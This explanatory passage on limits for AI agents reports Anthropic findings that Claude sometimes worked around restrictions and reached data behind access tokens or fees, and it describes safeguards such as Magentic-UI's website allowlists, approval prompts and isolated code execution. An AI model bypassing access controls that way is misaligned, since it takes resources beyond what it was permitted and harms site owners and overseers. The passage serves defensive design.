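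Training an agent to stop does not guarantee that it will. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude often worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In some, it reached data that a website had put behind an access token or a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. These examples don't show how common the behaviour is, and in ordinary Claude Code sessions, 12% of the agent's stops were requests for missing credentials or access. Evidently, an agent that meets this kind of obstacle sometimes asks and sometimes works around it.

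For actions that could do serious harm, developers therefore need limits that hold even if the agent never asks. Magentic-UI's users can list the websites its browser may visit, and the agent needs their approval to open any others. Magentic-UI also runs code in an isolated part of the computer. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.
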